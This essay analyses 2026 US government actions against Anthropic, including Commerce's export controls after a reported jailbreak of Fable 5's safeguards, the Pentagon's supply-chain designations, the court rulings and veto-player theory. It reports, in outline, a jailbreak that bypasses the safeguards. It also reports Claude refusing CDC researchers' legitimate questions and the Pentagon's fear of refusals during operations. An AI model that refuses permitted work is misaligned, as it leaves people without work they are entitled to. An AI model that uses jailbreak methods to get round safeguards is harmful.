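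Lutnick imposed the requirement through an is-informed letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell a company that it needs a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traced the letter to a regulation that lets BIS do this if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS often sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and they usually concern particular customers. Lutnick's letter instead covered every country and every foreign person.

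The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. When a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a German engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to Germany. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

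Americans could still legally use the models. But the order took effect immediately, Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the only safe way to block foreigners was to shut off access for everyone. Lutnick apparently intended this. In a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quoted, Amodei told him the controls meant the model could not stay available, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

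The legal basis looks weak, mainly because users never receive the model. They send a request to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, without seeing the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that calling this a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch. The regulations' definition of a deemed export excludes even object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown noted that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think BIS does not already have it.

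Commerce could reply that access to a model might give away some of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this.

Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In thezvi's view, Anthropic might well have won a case of its own, but suing would have largely ended its chances of a settlement. This limits how much the courts can protect companies, because one that needs its product back within days and will deal with the same officials again has good reason to bargain even when the law favours it.

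### Was the danger serious?

The government's initial concern was reasonable, because anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's safeguards would have the hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials say they asked for a fix and Anthropic brushed them off. Albergotti's source said the suspected Chinese access was also part of the reason for the controls, although Anthropic said the White House never raised it in the talks about the jailbreak.

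The Chinese connection would at least explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's finding concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it gave little reason to restrict Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use. Doubts about who those partners were would be a reason to restrict it.

The jailbreak itself looks much less alarming. Anthropic tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems ask every day.

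A harmless demonstration can still reveal a weak safeguard, but the weakness matters only if the same method would have given users abilities that only Mythos has. To test this, thezvi suggested taking real software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, and seeing whether people using the jailbreak on Fable 5 exploit it more successfully than people using the weaker models. No government agency has published results from such a test.

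Officials also had to explain why they left other companies' models unrestricted. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. That rule is coherent, but the government had not published it, and Amazon's demonstration didn't show Fable 5 doing anything that the unrestricted models could not do.

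Security experts objected within two days. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The signatories argued that other leading models shared the problem and that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). More than 40 people had signed by Sunday evening, and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris said she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of what security experts thought of the policy than of how serious the jailbreak was.

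### The terms of release

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later took a leading role and met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction.

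On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place for four more days.

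Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order is even weaker.

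The other terms went well beyond the jailbreak. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, listed what Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to:

- to look for security risks and deal with them proactively
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Commerce can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

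Much of this resembles what Order 14409 asks companies to do voluntarily. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls as head of BIS, linked the two at a House hearing in July. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they did not follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reported. His answer puts pressure on companies to take part in a system that is formally voluntary.

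### GPT-5.6 and policy by private letter

OpenAI took that pathway without receiving an export control letter. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their names with the government. It called the limit a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

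The request is evidence that the administration was not only punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It fits the rule the official had described to Axios two weeks earlier, that any model at Mythos's level would need to go through the administration. But OpenAI's customers had no published standard to explain why they had to wait.

Critics from both parties objected to this way of governing. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that major policy increasingly comes in private letters to single companies instead of in rules that apply to everyone. At the same hearing, Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of funding more enforcement. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a system in which companies may have to deal with personalities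 as much as policy. Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cited, compared approval without standards to a beauty contest in which companies compete to please the regulator.

Kessler replied to Self that more regulation does not automatically mean more security. He is right that a bad rule can be worse than none, but the government was already regulating Anthropic and OpenAI, so the choice was between written and unwritten rules.

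Some critics put part of the blame on Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quoted Yann LeCun, a former head of AI research at Meta, who said the company had brought this on itself with its warnings. Those warnings probably made officials quicker to believe the worst, but they do not explain why nobody had decided in advance how to check a report like Amazon's.

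### The four questions applied

**Did the government state a reason?** It gave only a partial one. In his letter, Lutnick cited a legal ground, the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Officials gave fuller explanations anonymously or on social media, variously stressing the jailbreak, Anthropic's attitude and Chinese access.

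Amazon's report was new evidence, but it is unclear how carefully the government checked it. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said the assessment was CAISI's job.

**Did Lutnick consult the responsible bodies?** Treasury and the White House took part, but Kessler confirmed that there was no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their approval for an is-informed letter. Lifting the controls apparently involved more agencies than imposing them. Two weeks later, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

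**Those affected could hardly have predicted the order.** In May 2025 Commerce had said it would scrap a Biden-era rule that controlled exports of model weights, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over the telecommunications company around the beginning of June, roughly a week before Fable 5's launch. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut off that partner without any such threat. Even if the White House is right, the threat concerned a suspect partner and did not suggest that a jailbreak would also lead to export controls.

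The decision to lift the controls was better supported. Lutnick gave reasons, Anthropic had a new safeguard, and several agencies had examined the models. By the definition used earlier, the decision was both a reversal and a revision. Its timing was still hard to foresee. In mid-June, prediction markets implied only about a 55% chance that Fable 5 would be back by 1 July, the day it returned.

### Would a published procedure have helped?

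On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published. They asked what tests Commerce relied on, whether other models had the same ability, when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and who would decide whether to restore access. Under a good procedure, officials would have answered most of these questions before anyone reported a jailbreak. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technologies.

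Such a procedure would also need a way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. Officials could have checked this quickly, since Anthropic was already pointing to GPT-5.5 as a comparison on the evening of the order.

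The government could also publish its standard. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS list the technical features that make any company's model subject to control, using an existing category for newly controlled items. Companies could then know in advance which models are covered. It would still be unclear whether remote access counts as an export, which only Congress or the courts could settle.

A procedure would not have removed the distrust between Anthropic and the White House, and it might have been too slow for a real emergency. Order 14409's testing system was not due until about the beginning of August, so officials had no finished process to use in June. If a jailbreak had really turned Fable 5 into a hacking tool for anyone with an account, a delay of a few hours could have mattered. Thezvi thought the evidence was absurd but still argued that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when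 asked and disputed the request afterwards. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

But the need for speed justifies only a short pause. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to take down only Fable 5 for, say, three days, left Mythos 5 with its trusted partners, and used the time to test Amazon's claim. Instead, the controls applied "until further notice" and lasted 18 days. Urgency might excuse the lack of an explanation in that Friday afternoon's letter, but it is a poor reason for giving the public none over the next two weeks.

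## What happens when government departments follow different AI policies?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the Pentagon had already been trying to cut the company off for more than three months. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use Claude, the company's AI model. President Trump had also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Yet by April the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the company's most powerful model.

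### The contract dispute

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

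In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous killing. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The company also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would give Americans little protection. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

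The Pentagon's main concern was control. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about who would decide.

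Two incidents made officials doubt that they could rely on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the rules. An Anthropic executive later questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but a commander could still reasonably worry about a supplier that might raise doubts during an operation.

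On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* reports that some senators called the position "incoherent and extreme".

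### The president's instruction and the agencies' response

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

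The Pentagon wrote its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Michael signed on Monday 2 March. The memo called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, and Hegseth formally designated the company on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Civilian agencies mostly obeyed at once. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform that Friday. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Lin's ruling lists eight civilian agencies that ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, including the State Department, Homeland Security and Energy. Five others, among them NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, took only interim steps. Several more agencies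 that Anthropic had sued took no relevant action, though some may have had no Anthropic products to remove.

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's instruction and Hegseth's directive while the case went on. So civilian agencies that used Anthropic's products after that date were not disobeying an instruction in force.

### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on 7 April. Later that month, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA was using it. The story relies on two unnamed sources, one of whom said use was spreading elsewhere in the Pentagon. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. It is unclear how the NSA was using the model, though other organisations with access were mostly scanning their own systems for weaknesses.

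Lin's ruling also mentions the NSA's use, along with NASA's, but it relies on news reports, so it does not independently confirm the story. The evidence that the government was working with Anthropic on Mythos is firmer, because nobody in the case disputed that Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies and given government partners access. Government lawyers offered no evidence to explain why agencies would work with a company that supposedly posed an intolerable risk.

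The NSA's position differed from NASA's because a separate Pentagon order against Anthropic, which Lin's injunction did not cover, was still in force. That order gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove the company's products, so military units could keep using the Claude models they already had. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war. Adopting a new model is harder to reconcile with a plan to remove all of them. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" that the government as a whole was handling.

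The White House may have approved what looks from outside like departments defying the president. On 17 April Amodei met Wiles, who was still chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Bessent to discuss the government's use of Mythos. Around the same time the White House's budget office was reportedly setting up procedures for agencies to use the model. If those reports are right, the White House changed its policy on Anthropic without announcing it, while the Pentagon kept defending the old policy in court.

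### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws. The company had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement law that followed worries in 2010 about attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
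| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Which court heard the challenge | The federal district court in San Francisco | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

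Under the 2018 act, challenges go directly to the appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 8 April that court refused to suspend the Section 4713 order while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The decision left Anthropic subject to the Section 4713 designation, although it was protected from the Pentagon's other designation.

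In August, Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and permanently barred the government from enforcing it. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After the company showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model it had delivered, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

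The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors, and its records did not describe any less intrusive measures it had considered. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

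Days later Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The Section 4713 designation was still in force, so his statement was legally correct, even though it sounded like defiance of the court.

In September, the appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but reasoned that its motives do not matter under Section 4713. The majority thought the Pentagon's fear of a refusal during an operation was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges relied partly on Claude's earlier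 refusal to answer researchers' questions at another agency. Lin had given the same incident little weight because that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a risk merely because it can enforce a contract term the Pentagon considers too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The concern seems justified. Developers train all the leading models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading the Pentagon could probably designate any of these developers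 a risk.

Both rulings can stand because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The judges' views of the Pentagon's motives are much harder to reconcile. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon issued the order because Anthropic had refused a contract term, and that the company's advocacy had nothing to do with it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

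On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

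By late November 2026, therefore, one designation of Anthropic was under a permanent injunction and the other was still in force. The Pentagon could keep the company out of defence contracts but had no valid basis for Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with it. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael was still calling the company a supply-chain risk on television.

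### Why the departments diverged

The departments have different jobs. Hegseth wanted suppliers that could not refuse a lawful military use. The NSA had an obvious interest in Mythos because it works on cybersecurity. An official's priorities can also change. Bessent announced on 2 March that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and six weeks later he was discussing Mythos with Amodei.

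Agencies also have their own budgets and legal powers. Section 3252 lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain national security systems, but he cannot use it to stop NASA from buying software. Shared purchasing can limit this independence. When GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its platform, every agency that got Claude there lost access at the same time.

Trump's instruction left room for selective compliance because it was a social media post with a six-month phase-out for some departments and no stated procedure for exceptions. One agency could order a permanent end to its use of Claude while another suspended access and waited for guidance, and both could say they were following the president. No agency is known to have openly refused before the injunction, so the evidence for selective compliance in that period is mostly about how far agencies went.

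Officials who dislike a policy can also take their case to the White House. According to Axios, some people in the administration wanted the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic to end so that they could use the company's tools. After the April meeting with Wiles and Bessent, sources expected the next steps to focus on departments other than the Pentagon. That arrangement would give each side part of what it wanted without settling whether Anthropic was dangerous, much like the bargains in Allison's Model III.

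### When independence helped and when it caused confusion

If the reports about the NSA are right, the agency probably corrected part of a poor decision by acting independently. A strict ban would have denied it a powerful new tool for finding security flaws just as other organisations were starting to use it. The Pentagon could have protected itself without a ban by testing the model and limiting where it ran. Agencies that only suspended Claude also made a sensible choice, perhaps by accident, because they could restore access after the injunction more easily than if they had cancelled their contracts.

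But the NSA's reported exception did not correct the policy for anyone else. It also undermined the government's case, since Lin cited the work on Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials feared sabotage.

Suppliers had a much harder time. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members were ending contracts and had no clear guidance on what to do when Claude had helped produce something they sold to the government.

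Confusion continued after the split rulings. According to Mondaq, contractors have no automatic duty to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised defence contractors to treat the order as an active requirement. A company that sells the same software to NASA and the Air Force might have to maintain two versions, and dropping Claude altogether could well be cheaper. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone involved.

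The NSA's reported use of Mythos mainly affected its own work, and the agency could presumably judge the risks better than most others. Contractors, by contrast, had to follow instructions from several departments at once and could not exempt themselves without risking a breach of contract. Departmental independence is therefore most useful when an agency decides about its own operations, and most harmful when several agencies give orders to the same outsider.

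### Do departments owe elected leaders obedience?

Trump and Hegseth had a serious democratic argument on their side. Voters elected the president, not the NSA's managers or Anthropic's executives. If departments follow only the instructions they like, voters cannot tell who is responsible for a policy or change it by electing someone else. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

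This argument is strong for the military's choice of AI systems. Even Lin, who ruled against the government on almost everything, said the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. The argument is weaker as a defence of punishing a company for criticism, or of forbidding contractors to deal with that company in unrelated business. An election does not give a president power to order agencies to break the law. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but she held that agencies had violated the First Amendment by carrying out his instruction.

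Officials could not have been sure of that result on 27 February, and a government would work badly if each official acted on their own guess about how a judge would rule. Officials also need to know the president's policy. In April, an official following Hegseth would have been removing Anthropic's products, while one following the budget office would reportedly have been preparing to use Mythos.

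A written exception would address much of this. The NSA could have requested permission to use Mythos in writing, stating its reasons and safeguards, and the president or defense secretary could have approved or refused. Trump's June memorandum on national security already allows exceptions to its rule on ending contracts. Such a procedure leaves elected leaders in charge and lets departments object to a bad instruction before they carry it out or quietly ignore it.

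## Does dividing power make policy steadier?

Many separate officials and agencies dealt with Anthropic in 2026, and the resulting policy was very unsteady. This seems to contradict an old idea in constitutional design, that spreading power among several bodies protects a country from one leader's changes of mind. But "dividing power" can mean two different things.

Under a divided veto, several bodies must agree before policy changes. An American statute, for example, needs the House, the Senate and usually the president. Under a divided initiative, several bodies can each act without the others' consent. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic and the Pentagon's supply-chain risk designations are examples, because each department used its own legal powers.

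### A worked example

Suppose a leader attempts a policy reversal with probability 0.3 each quarter, and none of these attempts responds to new evidence. A leader who can act alone will make 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 reversals a year on average. If two other bodies must both consent, and each does so independently with probability 0.5, both will consent to 25% of the attempts on average. The average then falls to 0.3 reversals a year, or about one every three years and four months.

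The same veto also stops useful measures. Suppose that in an emergency the leader proposes the right response with probability 0.9, and each body approves it with probability 0.8. The measure passes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.58, instead of 0.9.

| Who must agree | Unwarranted reversals per year | Chance that a needed emergency measure passes |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 1.2 | 0.90 |
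| The leader and two independent bodies | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| The leader and any two of three independent bodies | 0.6 | 0.81 |
| The leader and two bodies that always agree with each other | 0.6 | 0.72 |

Whether the veto is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Requiring both bodies' consent prevents 0.9 unwarranted reversals a year, but it lowers the chance of a needed response in each emergency by about 32 percentage points. If there is one emergency a year, the veto is worthwhile as long as a missed response does less than about 2.8 times as much harm as an unwarranted reversal. If there is one emergency every ten years, the limit rises to about 28 times. The veto would then be worthwhile in most fields, but a missed response to a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than 28 unwarranted reversals.

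Policy becomes less steady when several departments can each start new policies alone. Suppose there are five such departments, and each has a 0.1 probability of surprising companies in a given quarter. The chance of at least one surprise that quarter is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. No single department looks erratic, since each causes a surprise only once every two and a half years on average, but a company that deals with all five can expect two a year.

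All these figures assume that the bodies decide independently, which is often untrue. If the two bodies with vetoes always reach the same decision, they act as one body, and reversals rise from 0.3 to 0.6 a year. If the leader can dismiss the heads of both, they may consent almost automatically, and the figure climbs back towards 1.2. The example also assumes that a leader who is refused doesn't try more often.

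A shared cause makes surprises from the five departments rarer but larger. If all five respond to the same signal, such as a presidential post, none of them acts in 90% of quarters and all of them act at once in the other 10%.

### When more approvals help

The numbers above are invented, but the trade-off is general. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of arranging two fallible decision-makers, each of whom accepts a given project with probability *p*. If both must approve, the project goes ahead with probability *p*². If a project that one rejects can still go to the other, it goes ahead with probability 2*p* − *p*². The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is never negative, so requiring both approvals stops more bad projects but also more good ones.

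Sah and Stiglitz also showed that the case for letting either one approve gets stronger as the pool of proposals improves. With the approval rates used above (0.8 for good proposals and 0.5 for bad ones) and equal stakes, this works better than requiring both to approve when more than about 61% of proposals are good. An erratic leader's proposals are presumably worse than average, which is a reason to require more approvals. The same reasoning counts against heavy vetoes over a competent agency.

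Other rules fall between these extremes. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, found the best voting rule for a committee whose members are equally likely to reject a good project and accept a bad one. A simple majority is best when good and bad proposals balance, and a stricter rule is best when the pool of proposals is worse. Unanimity makes sense only for a small committee that faces very poor proposals. In the worked example, requiring consent from any two of three bodies halves the number of reversals and still lets through 81% of emergency measures.

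### Veto players

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, started from what officials want, since real officials do not decide by tossing coins. A veto player is a person or body who must consent before a policy can change. In his model, each possible policy is a point on a map, and each veto player prefers policies closer to a favourite point. A player will accept any policy closer to that point than the present one is, so the acceptable policies form a circle around the favourite point. Policy can change only to a point inside every player's circle.

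Adding a veto player can shrink this overlap but never enlarge it. The overlap also shrinks as the players' preferred policies move further apart. Policy should therefore be most stable where many veto players disagree widely.

A new veto player makes no difference, however, if its preferred policy lies between those of the existing players, because it will accept anything they all accept. Tsebelis called such a player "absorbed". The French president can refuse to sign government decrees, for example, but this hardly matters when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. When François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, so the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as laws.

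Counting the offices that must approve a decision can therefore exaggerate how well a system restrains its leader. Requiring both the commerce secretary and the defense secretary to approve a restriction on an AI company would add little protection if both wanted what the president wanted.

The theory has reasonable support. In sixteen European countries, Tsebelis found fewer significant labour laws where the veto players were further apart ideologically. Until 1987, the European Union's member governments in practice decided by unanimity, which gave each a veto. After they moved to qualified majority voting, they adopted hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

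The American evidence fits the theory less well. The political scientist David Mayhew found that significant laws were about as common when the two parties shared control of the government as when one party held all of it. Tsebelis replied that ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so major bills usually need support from both parties anyway. His explanation is plausible, but it also shows how easily someone can find the relevant veto player after seeing the result.

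Tsebelis did not consider stability good in itself, because veto players protect bad policies as firmly as good ones. He cited Daniel Treisman, who studied 87 countries in the 1970s and 1980s and found that federal systems, which have many veto players, tended to lock in low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in developing ones. A country that added vetoes to its AI policy today would also protect whatever rules it already had.

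Vetoes over legislation can also give agencies and courts more freedom, because legislators who cannot agree on new laws cannot overrule how agencies and courts interpret existing ones. When European governments needed unanimity to pass laws, the European Court of Justice advanced integration through its rulings. Its role declined once majority voting made new laws easier to pass.

American AI policy has a similar problem. Congress had not settled whether remote access to a model counts as an export, but in June 2026 Commerce acted as though it does. Executive orders and is-informed letters face none of the vetoes that statutes do, so the United States can be slow to pass an AI law and still change its AI policy overnight.

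### The case for overlap

There is also a respectable defence of divided initiative. The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder because the pilot used other features of the plane to compensate. Landau thought that government reformers remove this kind of protection when they try to eliminate all duplication between agencies.

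The argument draws on John von Neumann's proof that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. If one component fails 10% of the time, two independent components both fail 1% of the time, and three all fail 0.1% of the time. Each extra component costs about the same and cuts the risk that all of them fail by a factor of ten. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) contrasts this with a process of 100 steps that must all succeed. Even if each step works 99% of the time, the whole process works only about 37% of the time. A long chain of required approvals has the same weakness in an emergency.

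Overlap also helps people notice mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau warned that nobody could detect errors in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". The blog gives the example of the Defense Department, which was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch when SpaceX's Falcon 9 showed that a launch to low Earth orbit could cost less than $100 million.

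The case for having more than one agency test AI models is strong. If CAISI and the NSA each had an 80% chance of finding a dangerous ability and worked independently, at least one would find it 96% of the time. A second test gives the government more information without giving a company a second set of orders. The case for letting several agencies issue orders is much weaker, because a company has to obey every order, including mistaken ones.

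The backups must also be unlikely to fail for the same reason. A Boeing 747 has four engines and can fly on fewer, but volcanic ash near Jakarta once stopped all four on a British Airways flight. Similarly, two agencies that ran the same test on the same version of a model could miss the same danger. Sah added that people distort information as they pass it on, so even an unlimited number of decision-makers would not produce a perfect organisation.

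Sah also argued for spreading authority by analogy with investment. Dividing a country's wealth among ten randomly chosen, independent managers produces the same average return as giving it all to one, but with swings about a third as large. Similarly, a country that concentrates power may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew, widely credited with Singapore's success, or one like Idi Amin of Uganda. Sah claimed only that concentrated power should make results more variable, not that the average result is the same in real countries.

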